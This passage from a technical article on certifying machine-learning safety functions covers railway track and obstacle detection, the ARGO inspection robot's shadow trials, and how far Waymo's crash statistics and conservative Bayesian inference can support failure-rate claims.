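3. It tests whether the two lines could be parallel rails 1,435 mm apart, with curves and slopes that occur on a railway.
4. It calculates the distance to the end of the verified path, or reports zero if a test fails.

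The safety requirement is that the reported distance must never exceed the actual clear distance. The argument that the system meets this requirement rests entirely on the checker. If the network outputs nonsense, the checker rejects it and the train stops, so the network's error rate affects punctuality but not safety. The demonstration network was trained on only 650 images from a train simulation game and reached an accuracy of about 90%.

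Therefore only the checker needs a SIL, not the network. Finding the track in an arbitrary image is difficult, but checking for edges along two given lines is fairly easy. Engineers can write a specification for the checker and verify its code in the usual way, and Henon thinks this could make the highest safety levels achievable.

Correct code is not enough, because the argument also relies on Henon's claim that only a clear track can look like two parallel lines with the right spacing. But both rails may stay visible when a person is standing between them. They may also stay visible when someone is standing just outside them, where the train could hit that person because it is about 3 m wide and overhangs each rail by roughly three quarters of a metre. A drooping overhead wire may also leave the rails visible. The checker would approve the path in all these cases.

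It would also approve the neighbouring track, whose geometry is equally good, so near a junction the system needs to know which way the points are set. It cannot predict that someone is about to step onto the line. Small obstacles on a rail are hard to detect at long range. In the image from a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, rails 500 m away are five pixels apart, and each rail head is about a quarter of a pixel wide. The demonstration used ordinary cameras without zoom, and Henon acknowledges that its distance estimates were poor. A real system would combine several kinds of sensor.

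According to Henon, the method suits problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Finding an unbroken pair of rails is one such problem, so the checker could stop a train when a fallen tree or a car blocks the line. The method does not suit showing that nobody is standing near the track, so the railway still needs a detector for people and a statistical test of how often it misses someone.

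### When a rejected answer makes the train less safe

The German project KI-LOK tried a similar checker on railway signals. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes the prototype. A network finds a signal in the image, and a conventional program then accepts or rejects the result by looking for features such as the expected outlines. The developers had not yet verified this checker, which is the part of the design that has to be trustworthy.

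Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, tested a driverless freight train in a simulated shunting yard, using images from videos of the real track. They ran each arrangement 500 times. Without a checker or a map, the train always stopped at a signal that did not exist, so every run was safe but the train barely moved. They then gave the controller a map of the signal positions, so that it ignored signals reported elsewhere and stopped if it could not find a signal where the map showed one. With the map alone, 83% of runs were free of dangerous situations. Adding the checker reduced this to 63%.

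The checker rejected all the false detections, but it also rejected many correct ones, including stop signals. A train stops when the checker rejects a proposed clear track, but it may keep going if the checker rejects a correctly detected stop signal. When Gruteser and colleagues exempted stop signals from checking, 80% of runs were safe.

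## Running an inspection robot alongside human inspectors

A railway can collect an operating history for a model without relying on the model's outputs. In shadow operation, the model runs on live inputs and engineers record its outputs, while people or an older system still make the decisions. Deutsche Bahn plans such a trial in its ARGO project. A robot drives under high-speed trains and photographs them, and a model checks the images for defects.

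The dangerous failure here is a missed defect, since a false alarm only means that someone has to look again. Europe's Rail's *Safety in the use of mobile robotics in the track area* (2026) describes a list of just over 100 risks from maintenance robots. The list includes the risk that inaccurate inspection results can lead maintenance staff to decisions that make the railway less safe.

Walter and Hegemann (2024), who both work for Deutsche Bahn, describe the company's ARGO robot in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*. Qualified staff currently inspect each train by eye before it exceeds a set distance, and ARGO would take over part of this work. The prototype has five cameras, one of them on a movable arm, and an operator can steer it from a tablet. It is a different machine from the undercarriage robot of the same name that belongs to the Italian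 operator Trenitalia and appears on the Europe's Rail project page *FP3*.

Nearly all inspection images show intact parts, so Walter and Hegemann consider it infeasible to collect and label enough examples of defects. They suggest anomaly detection instead. A neural network converts images of intact parts into sets of numbers, called features, and a statistical procedure learns the usual range of these features. Each new image gets a score for how far its features lie outside that range. In their example, a torn electrical connection gets a high score. Before the trial, engineers have to choose the score that triggers an alarm, and they can't change it once the trial starts.

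### Why the project had no rulebook or comparable system

Walter and Hegemann considered all three ways of justifying a risk under European railway law.

They found no code of practice that directly covers the conventional software, so they chose one by analogy. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, was not specific enough. EN 50716 covers signalling and on-board software. ARGO is neither, but Deutsche Bahn's safety department treats it as comparable because an inspection at fixed distances works like a sensor on the train that reports only occasionally. Using EN 50716 also means that its "not recommended" entry on machine learning applies.

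They found no suitable code of practice for the model itself. A research institute working for Deutsche Bahn reviewed rulebooks from the car, medical, aviation and railway industries. Many were unfinished, and the published ones covered only parts of the work. The EU's AI Act has too little technical detail to help, and in 2024 it was still unclear whether ARGO would count as a high-risk system under it.

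There was no comparable system either. The Finnish VR FleetCare Scanner checks for loose bolts, leaks and broken springs, and a Swiss measuring train uses AI to find defects in rails. According to Walter and Hegemann, such systems assist maintenance staff and have not proved reliable enough to replace manual inspection entirely. Savenkova and Stolchnev (2026) report in *DB Cargo expands technical wagon inspection procedures* that the German freight operator has begun testing a newer system, with underfloor cameras and microphones, at a marshalling yard in Munich.

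The remaining option was explicit risk estimation. Experts listed the hazards and rated their consequences. They sorted the unacceptable hazards that involve AI into groups such as labelling, image quality, testing and monitoring. For each group they drew a tree that breaks a safety goal down into measures, and the supplier has to show that it has carried out each one. Despite its name, the method has so far produced requirements rather than a tolerable miss rate, and the numbers have to come from the trial.

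### The shadow experiment

For a set period, the robot and a human worker inspect the same trains at the same time. Engineers then compare how often each misses a defect, using an agreed list of the defects actually present. They also have to define the trial conditions, such as the lighting and the types of train. Walter and Hegemann require a "specified and reasoned" period but do not give its length.

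The pass mark comes from a principle in the railway standard EN 50126-2, *globalement au moins équivalent* (GAME, "overall at least equivalent"). Under this principle, a new or modified system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces. The human inspector is therefore the benchmark, even though the project did not count the inspector as a comparable system.

Suppose the trains in a trial have 1,000 defects. Inspectors overlook 10% of them, the model misses 5%, and 40 defects escape both.

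| | Inspector finds | Inspector overlooks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model finds | 890 | 60 | 950 |
| Model misses | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The comparison between the model and the inspector depends only on the 70 defects that one found and the other missed. If they were equally good, each of these disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other. The railway could therefore decide in advance to stop after 11 disagreements and pass the model if it had missed the defect in at most two. A model that is only as good as the inspector would pass 3% of the time, and the model in the table would pass about 80% of the time.

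With seven disagreements per 100 defects, the trial needs about 160 defects. If a workshop inspects ten trains a day and one in ten has a defect, the trial takes a little over five months. But Walter and Hegemann report that real images of broken parts are scarce. If only one inspection in 1,000 reveals a broken part, the same trial for broken parts alone would take more than 40 years.

If all defects are counted together, the robot can make up for a defect it missed by finding one that the inspector missed. Walter and Hegemann leave the question of whether to allow this to future research, but suggest that it might be acceptable only between functions with the same SIL. The word "overall" in the principle favours allowing it, and by a simple count the model in the table does better, with 10 misses to the inspector's 60. But if the model's 10 misses were cracked brake discs and the inspector's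 60 were loose covers, replacing the inspector would make the trains more dangerous. Counting each level of severity separately is safer, although it makes the trial longer.

If the railway measures the robot and the inspectors in the same trial, it needs no outside figure for human performance. Walter and Hegemann find such figures hard to obtain, because existing railway research mostly concerns drivers and dispatchers. However, the inspectors must work as they normally do. If they know about the comparison, they may look more carefully than usual, which makes the pass mark too strict.

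The human inspectors must not see the robot's alarms. *Common Framework Orientations* (Joly, 2024) sorts inspection robots into five grades by how much they decide. At the third grade, a person inspects the train and the robot only adds information, and the railway has to show that the person does not come to rely on it. At the fourth, the robot clears the parts for which its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. At the fifth, it works alone, and the railway must show that it is at least as good as a human expert. Joly expects the underbody robot to reach the third grade during the EU project and the two higher ones later. This fits the project's aims, since CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* mostly describes prototype demonstrations, with certification still to come.

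### When inspectors and the model overlook the same defects

The table assumes that all 1,000 defects are known, but an ordinary operating record includes only the defects that someone found. Engineers who use the inspectors' reports as the reference would check the model against only 900 defects. It missed ten of these, so they would calculate a miss rate of 1.1%, when the true rate is 5%.

This error arises because the model and the inspectors tend to overlook the same defects. If the model's misses had nothing to do with theirs, it would miss 45 of the 900 defects they found, and the calculation would correctly give 5% despite the inspectors' own mistakes. Shared misses are likely because dirt or a cable can hide a crack from both a person and a camera. Railway International's *AI-Assisted Wagon Inspection in Rail Freight* also notes that visual checks may miss defects at an early stage.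 In anomaly detection, the model learns what is normal from images that people believed to be free of defects. If inspectors always overlook a certain kind of crack, images of it end up among the normal ones, and the model learns to ignore it.

Engineers might try to improve the reference by adding the 60 defects that only the model found, once an expert has confirmed them. The model's apparent miss rate then falls slightly further, to 10 in 960. The inspectors' apparent miss rate is 6.3%, although their true rate is 10%. The model therefore appears to miss a sixth as many defects as the inspectors, when it actually misses half as many.

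In the worst case, all 50 of the model's misses are among the 100 defects that the inspectors overlooked. The record then contains 900 defects and no misses, which seems to support a miss rate below 0.33% at 95% confidence. In the table for functions that act on demand, that rate falls in SIL 2, while the true rate of 5% falls in SIL 1.

A longer trial does not help. If inspectors overlook a tenth of all defects, then

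true miss rate = 0.9 × miss rate on defects they find + 0.1 × miss rate on defects they overlook.

The record contains no information about the last term. If the model misses everything the inspectors miss, the true rate is at least 10%, however many trains they have inspected. Without further evidence, such a record cannot support even a SIL 1 claim.

The 40 defects that both the model and the inspectors overlook do not affect which of the two is better, because they count equally against both. A shadow trial can therefore show that the model is at least as good as the inspectors even if nobody knows the miss rate of either. This comparison alone cannot show that the model meets a SIL, because that depends on its actual miss rate.

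### Blind second inspections and planted defects

One remedy is a second inspector who sees neither the first inspector's report nor the model's alarms. If the second inspector finds 90 of the 100 overlooked defects, only 1% of all defects remain unknown, which improves the worst case for the model. If the second inspector tends to miss the same defects as the first and finds only 50, then 5% remain unknown.

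Two inspections also allow an estimate of how many defects both missed, by a method that biologists use to count animals. If the inspectors find 900 defects each and 810 of these are the same, the estimated total is 900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000. The estimate assumes that the inspectors miss defects independently of each other. Suppose there are 1,000 defects, and the second inspector finds 850 of the 900 that the first found and 50 of the 100 that the first missed. The estimate is then 953. Together they have found 950, so only three defects seem to remain when the real number is 50.

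Agreement between people who label images can mislead in the same way. Deutsche Bahn wants qualified maintenance staff to label the images using a standard guide, and Walter and Hegemann suggest measuring their consistency with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Two labellers who overlook the same tenth of the defects, but make no other mistakes, get a perfect kappa of 1. The proposed "uncertain" label is more useful because it marks images that should be checked again.

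The five-month trial involves about 1,600 inspections. If each takes two hours, repeating them all would take 3,200 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. Repeating a random tenth would take 320 hours but cover only about 16 defects. It would take less work to also store the images and review them whenever a workshop later finds a defect that must already have been there at the inspection.

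Planted defects avoid the problem of the unknown total, because the tester knows where they are. Walter and Hegemann mention attaching foreign objects to a train and deliberately damaging parts as ways to obtain images. In 2025, Swedish engineers set up defects for VIDAR, a track inspection robot, and according to Europe's Rail it found all of them.

If a model finds 59 varied planted defects without a miss, its miss rate on such defects is below 5% at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% requires 299 defects without a miss. If each defect takes half an hour to attach, document and remove, 299 take about 150 hours, far less than the second inspections. Someone also has to make sure that no planted defect is still on the train when it leaves the workshop.

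Planted defects can supply the missing term in the formula above. Suppose a tester plants 300 defects without telling the inspectors. They overlook 30, and the model misses 12 of those 30, or 40%. The corrected miss rate is then

0.9 × 1.1% + 0.1 × 40% = 5%.

Because 30 is a small number, the result could reasonably be anywhere from about 3% to 7%, but that range is still a much better estimate than the 1.1% figure.

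Realistic defects are hard to plant. A cable tie hanging from a bogie is easy to attach and easy to see, but a fine fatigue crack is hard to reproduce and hard to see. If the planted defects are easier to find than real ones, the measured miss rate is again too low. The tester should also vary the conditions. Ten conditions with three settings each have 59,049 combinations, but about 20 well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings at least once. Walter and Hegemann recommend this kind of selection because many failures depend on only one or two conditions. Tests chosen this way are good for finding weaknesses, but their results are not an estimate of the miss rate in service.

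### Obstacle detectors under a driver's responsibility

Train drivers already watch the line, so a railway could collect a record for an obstacle detector in much the same way. In 2022 the German legal scholar Dagmar Gesmann-Nuissl and her co-author Kunitz proposed doing this on a large scale. Because nobody can fully explain how a neural network reaches its decisions, they considered accepting extensive test series in place of an explanation, but had doubts because of the high risks on a railway. They preferred to put detectors into service with the driver still responsible until training and experience have raised the detectors to the standard required for SIL 4.

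The first half of the proposal is sound, because the driver can still brake if the detector misses something. But the proposal places this half at the third grade of automation, which it defines as having no driver. This half would have to take place at the second grade, where a driver can take over at any time.

The step to SIL 4 is much harder to defend. Demonstrating SIL 4 at 95% confidence takes 300 million failure-free hours, or 600 years for the fleet of 100 trains in the earlier example. A thousand trains would reach SIL 2 in seven months and SIL 3 in six years, but would need 60 years for SIL 4. Even 10,000 trains would need six years, and the proposal also calls for the detector to learn during that time, which would restart the count of failure-free hours.

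These figures assume that the railway notices every failure. Suppose a train meets an obstacle every 1,000 hours and the driver overlooks 1% of obstacles, the percentage that the safe.trAIn project used. If the detector misses the same ones, it fails 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is the upper limit of SIL 1. The driver's reports won't show these failures unless the train hits something. A trial that relies on the driver to notice failures can therefore support SIL 1 at best, however large the fleet. To support a higher level, the railway needs another reference, such as a second sensor.

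An obstacle detector may not need SIL 4. Gesmann-Nuissl led the research project behind the proposal. The project's final report, TU Chemnitz's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis des WIR!-Projekts KI-bezogene Test- und Zulassungsmethoden (SRCC-KI)*, derives a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour for obstacle detection and assigns it to SIL 1. Demonstrating this rate, the strictest in the SIL 1 band, takes 3 million failure-free hours, or seven months with a thousand trains. The railway would also have to discover more than 90% of the obstacles that drivers overlook.

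According to the same report, a developer cannot simply try out the AI in the field and base the safety argument on that experience. The tests have to be complete before the trial begins, and the trial only strengthens confidence in a system that has already passed them. TU Chemnitz allows a trial in which the new system runs beside the existing one without responsibility for safety, but had not examined how long it should last.

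A depot may be a good place to start building an operating record. A consortium led by Siemens is developing remote control for an ICE 4 high-speed train together with an AI-supported obstacle detector for use in depots. A human operator stays in control, and a train in a depot probably meets people on the track more often than one on an open line. The record would apply only to depots, though, because a detector that works at walking pace may still fail to recognise a person several hundred metres away.

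Gesmann-Nuissl and Kunitz also apply their proposal to a system in which a control centre would be responsible instead of a driver. Light in a fibre-optic cable beside the track registers the vibrations of passing trains, and software works out where each train is and whether it is complete. Shadow operation suits this system better in one respect, because axle counters already detect trains automatically and very reliably, so comparing the system with them would reveal almost every error. But the targets are far stricter, at 10⁻⁸ failures per hour if other equipment checks the result and 10⁻⁹ if none does. Monitoring a thousand track sections day and night would take 34 years without a failure to demonstrate the first target and more than 300 to demonstrate the second.

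## Road mileage of driverless cars as operating history

A fleet of 100 trains would need 60 years to collect the failure-free hours required for SIL 3. Driverless taxis collect hours much faster. Waymo, a sister company of Google, ran its taxis for roughly 100 million miles without a human driver in the first half of 2026, or 5 million hours at an average of 20 mph. Even with this many hours, what an operating history can support is limited because crash counts cover the whole car rather than one function, and the software keeps changing.

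### The RAND calculation of 2016

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Both worked at RAND, an American research institute. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as one trial, the formula for failure-free demands gives

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

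without a death, at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars' true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test of 5 billion miles would show that they are safer only half the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before they sell the cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure their safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

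In an email to the system safety mailing list titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags work just as well in a driverless car, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. About a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars would cover in a year.

The suggestion is practical, but it wrongly assumes that driverless cars crash in much the same ways as human drivers. By Waymo's count, its taxis have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions. The usual ratio of crashes to deaths may therefore not apply to driverless cars.

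### 271 million miles in hours

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, this is 13.6 million hours. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The last column allows for chance in the same way as a test plan that permits some failures.

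| Severity of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo crashes per hour | Upper limit per hour, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

If the average speed were 25 mph instead of 20, the hours would fall by a fifth and the hourly rates would rise by a quarter. The count of three serious crashes may also be too low, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and cannot always obtain a report in time.

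Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. The first row includes fatal crashes, so there were at most three, which supports a limit of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The American death rate in RAND's calculation is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at the same speed. The record therefore cannot show that the taxis kill fewer people. Even if there were no fatal crashes, the mileage would be just short of RAND's 275 million miles.

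For less severe crashes, several studies have found that the taxis do better than human drivers. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found significantly fewer crashes at all three levels of severity over 56.7 million miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, covers about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the institute's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

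How much safer Waymo's cars are than human drivers depends on the comparison. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes overall in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where IIHS had data for few miles, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, using a human crash rate that it adjusts to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most. The hourly rates in the table don't depend on a human benchmark, so they are a better starting point for a functional safety engineer.

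### Why a car's crash rate is not a function's failure rate

Looking up these hourly rates in the SIL table doesn't work, as pedestrian detection shows. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had 93. Seven in 13.6 million hours gives an upper limit of 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band.

The function that detects pedestrians may fail far more often than that. If it misses someone, the person may step back, another sensor may trigger the brakes, or the car may happen to pass with room to spare. Suppose one dangerous miss in 20 ends in an injury. The seven crashes then correspond to 140 misses, or 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is just outside SIL 1. If only one in 100 does, the failure rate is five times as high. Crash reports don't show what share of misses end in injury. Waymo could estimate it by searching its recordings for people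 the car failed to detect but didn't hit.

The crash rate can also make a function look worse than it is, because Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes, and in some of them another driver presumably ran into the taxi. Insurance claims reflect fault a little better. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. But even when another driver hits the taxi from behind, the taxi's software may have contributed by braking for something that was not there, so in city traffic, unlike on a railway, a false alarm can be a dangerous failure.

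Injury counts also depend on whether anyone is in the car. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. The same failure may injure someone in an occupied taxi but only damage an empty one. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone involved, and that airbag crashes, which don't depend on passengers, have fallen by about as much. This is a good answer for the comparison with human drivers, but an injury rate still doesn't measure how often the system fails.

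A limit for one function has to come from dividing up the risk of the whole car. The safety company exida does this in Fraunhofer's *Explainable Statistical Evaluation of an Automated Driving System Functionality*, starting from the death rate on German motorways, 1.41 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 100 km/h. It deducts 10⁻⁸ for random hardware failures and allots 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour to one frequent situation, another car cutting in. Demonstrating that figure from operation alone would take 150 million failure-free hours, eleven times Waymo's total. The result would still not be a SIL, because the standard for road vehicles has its own classes, and all such classes also require a suitable development process.

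Waymo's comparison is also limited to surface streets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company paused freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene.

### What a software release does to the record

The 271 million miles are the total for all of Waymo's software releases. Waymo says it pools them because splitting the record would leave too few miles in each part for firm conclusions, and because researchers commonly pool several manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how Waymo's service has affected the number of crashes so far. Whether the release now on the road is safe is a different question, which Waymo answers with a separate assessment before each release.

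Ladkin takes the strict view that the count restarts with every release. Restarting is less of a burden for a fleet of Waymo's size than for a railway. At the pace of early 2026, the taxis accumulate about 840,000 hours a month. If all of them run a new release, a month without a serious injury is just enough to show at 95% confidence that the release causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers.

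A month is not enough to show that the new release is as good as the old one. If the new release causes serious injuries ten times as often as the pooled average, there is still about a one in six chance that none occurs in the first month. Minor crashes would give an earlier warning if the fault also causes more of those. The larger problem is that nobody can collect these hours before the release, so the public takes part in the test.

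In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) reject basing safety decisions on predictions of the next release from the trend of earlier ones. Their example is the rate of disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over from the software. The rate had fallen over the years, but an average can fall even if some updates make the software worse. A forecast would not reflect a bad update until the next failure. Disengagements also depend on the driver. As the software improves, drivers trust it more and may overlook situations in which they should have taken over, so the rate can fall because drivers miss these situations rather than because fewer occur.

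### Conservative Bayesian inference

On the other view, evidence carries over to a new release if there are good grounds to think the release is no worse than the previous one. Calculating how much carries over requires combining test results with other grounds for confidence. Bayesian statistics can do this, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. The method has four steps for a single, unchanging version.

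1. The assessor states a goal ε, a failure rate that the developers tried to reach, and a prior confidence θ that they reached it.
2. The assessor sets the claim to demonstrate, a less strict failure rate p, and the confidence c required for it.
3. Many prior distributions fit these statements. The method picks the one that gives the least favourable result. After a failure-free test, it is the one in which the car has the rate ε with probability θ, and otherwise a rate just above p. A car that barely misses the target is the hardest kind of bad car to expose.
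4. Bayes' rule updates this prior with n failure-free miles.

Solving for n gives

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues take the death rate under human driving, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, as the claim and a hundredth of that rate as the goal. The last column of the table shows the results of the same formula for a railway function with a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour (the upper limit of SIL 1) and a goal of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

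| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Miles without a death | Failure-free hours for the railway function |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 571,000 |
| 50% | 273 million | 327,000 |
| 80% | 144 million | 173,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 83,000 |
| No prior (ordinary calculation) | 275 million | 300,000 |

For the fleet of 100 trains, 90% prior confidence shortens the test from seven months to two. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could reduce the testing needed for driverless cars to a feasible amount if confidence is already relatively high.

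Fewer miles are needed with 90% prior confidence because the odds that the car meets its goal are already 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the 69 million miles only have to roughly double the odds. With 10% prior confidence, the miles have to multiply the odds by 171 to reach 95%.

The method is conservative only in how it fills in what the assessor did not state, so if the 90% is wrong, the final 95% is wrong as well. If only half of all cars developed in this way meet the goal, the confidence after 69 million miles without a death is 68%. If only one in ten does, it is 19%. The shorter test also catches fewer bad cars. A car that kills exactly as often as human drivers has a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death, compared with 5% for RAND's 275 million.

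Zhao and colleagues would base the prior on safety subsystems simple enough for conventional verification, such as one that brings the car to a stop. They suggest asking what fraction of similar systems with similar proofs turned out to be free of safety faults. A figure of 90% would be hard to justify for a trained model without such a backup. Under this method, though, no number of failure-free miles can support a claim stricter than the stated goal, which is a useful safeguard.

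A single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million in the ordinary calculation, and from 69 million to about 1.6 billion in the conservative one with 90% prior confidence. The conservative figure rises so much because of a third assumption, the lowest death rate that any car could have, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile to allow for causes such as burst tyres. Once somebody has died, the least favourable prior gives every good car this minimum rate. A death is practically impossible at that rate, so it is strong evidence that the car is not a good one. With a minimum of 10⁻¹² the requirement would be about 0.9 billion miles, so the result depends heavily on a rate that nobody has measured.

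In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) makes the same complaint more generally. In Popov's example, two accidents in 500 miles make the conservative prediction too pessimistic to be useful. Popov also argues that the method is not always conservative, because it uses one accident probability for all conditions. The example has five operating conditions. One car drives 100 miles without an accident, 45 of them in the condition with the highest expected accident rate, which was supposed to make up only a tenth of its driving. Updating the accident rates and the mix of conditions together raises the predicted accident probability from about 0.23% to 0.30% per mile, whereas a method that only counts miles would lower it. Popov found that using a single probability made the prediction only slightly too optimistic in the example, so the sensitivity to a few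 accidents seems the more serious defect.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, deliberately depart from Bayes' rule. They monitor a model that detects traffic cones in a simulator. Their confidence in the model grows slowly while the share of cones it misses stays within a permitted limit, and drops at once when the share exceeds that limit. An operator could use such a rule to decide when to withdraw a release, but the resulting confidence score is not a bound on the failure rate, so it cannot replace the count of hours.

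### Carrying evidence over to a new version

For a new release, Zhao and colleagues add one more number, the confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old. The least favourable prior now contains three possibilities:

- both versions meet the goal, with probability θ + φ − 1;
- both just miss the target, with probability 1 − θ;
- the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the target, with probability 1 − φ.

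Miles driven with the old version reduce the chance that both versions miss the target, but they don't reduce the chance that the old version met the target and the new one misses it.

Suppose θ is 90% and the old version has completed its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. This last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's design but believes only that the new one is probably no worse. By the same formula, extending the old version's record to 271 million miles without a death would only reduce the 170 million to about 160 million.

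The strict and lenient views therefore differ less than they seem to. Almost all the old evidence carries over if confidence in the update is close to certainty, but little does at 80%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, found a similar result for an unchanged car that goes from winter to summer driving. They criticise the usual all-or-nothing treatment of old evidence, but in their example, with 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work.

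Zhao and colleagues mention simulator tests before each release and libraries of regression tests as ways a developer could justify 99%. Regression tests check that the new version still handles everything the old one did. Replaying old recordings works for a train's obstacle detector, because its output does not change what the camera sees until the train brakes. A car's software also steers. If the new version changes lane earlier than the old one did, the recording no longer shows how other drivers would react, and the developer needs a simulator to predict that.

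### Testing by scenario

Most car developers rely on scenario-based testing rather than mileage. They stage or simulate situations that could be dangerous, such as a child running out from behind a parked car, because waiting for enough of these to occur on the road would be slow, expensive and risky. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, object that this approach has no rule for when to stop testing and no measure of the risk that remains.

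Developers usually measure coverage, the share of a list of scenario types that they have tested, but coverage cannot be converted into a failure probability. A team that tests every type once without a failure has reached 100% coverage, but one success in a type is compatible, at 95% confidence, with failing in 95% of such scenarios. Zhao and colleagues propose to estimate the probability of failure per scenario instead, using an operational profile with scenarios as its inputs. This supplies the missing stopping rule, since testing can end when the upper confidence limit on this probability is below the tolerable value. However, developers then have to know how common each scenario type is in service.

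Zhao and colleagues show that whether scenario testing finds faults faster than random testing depends on which scenarios the faults affect. Suppose there are 100 types of scenario and 10,000 tests, and the car's only fault makes it fail in 1% of roadworks. If roadworks make up 0.1% of scenarios in service, a random sample contains about ten of them and has a 10% chance of revealing the fault. Giving each type 100 tests raises the chance to 63%. If roadworks make up 10% of scenarios, the random sample contains about 1,000 and almost certainly reveals the fault, while the chance with an even split is still 63%. Random tests are therefore better than targeted ones at finding the problems that cause most of the harm, though worse at finding rare problems.

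Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations give evidence about deaths that 271 million miles of driving cannot yet give. However, the scenarios come from human mistakes, so they include no crash of a kind that only a driverless car would cause.

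Exida responds by calculating the risk of a scenario with a model. For the car that cuts in, Fraunhofer describes a simulation that draws speeds, distances and reactions at random and calculates the severity of any collision. Over the full range of motorway traffic, the simulated system fell far short of the target. It met the target only when exida restricted the conditions, such as the difference in speed between the cars, and gave the car two different, independent subsystems. The calculation produces an estimate of the remaining risk, but exida had to estimate the distributions from experience because manufacturers had not released their fleet data.

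Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check of how closely a simulator's results match the road. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.3%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by at most two percentage points. The simulator fails at first, and passes only after improvements raise its near-miss rate to 2.9%. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios, add the two points as a margin, and conclude with 90% confidence that the true rate is between 0.7% and 5.0%.

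The 500 road scenarios alone would have given an upper limit of 4.7% at the same confidence. Adding the 50,000 simulated scenarios did not improve this limit, which is the figure that matters for safety, because the permitted difference of two percentage points adds more uncertainty than they remove. Zhao and colleagues present the example as a first demonstration and note that a smaller permitted difference would help. But confirming a smaller difference takes more real scenarios, as with safe.trAIn's simulated encounters.

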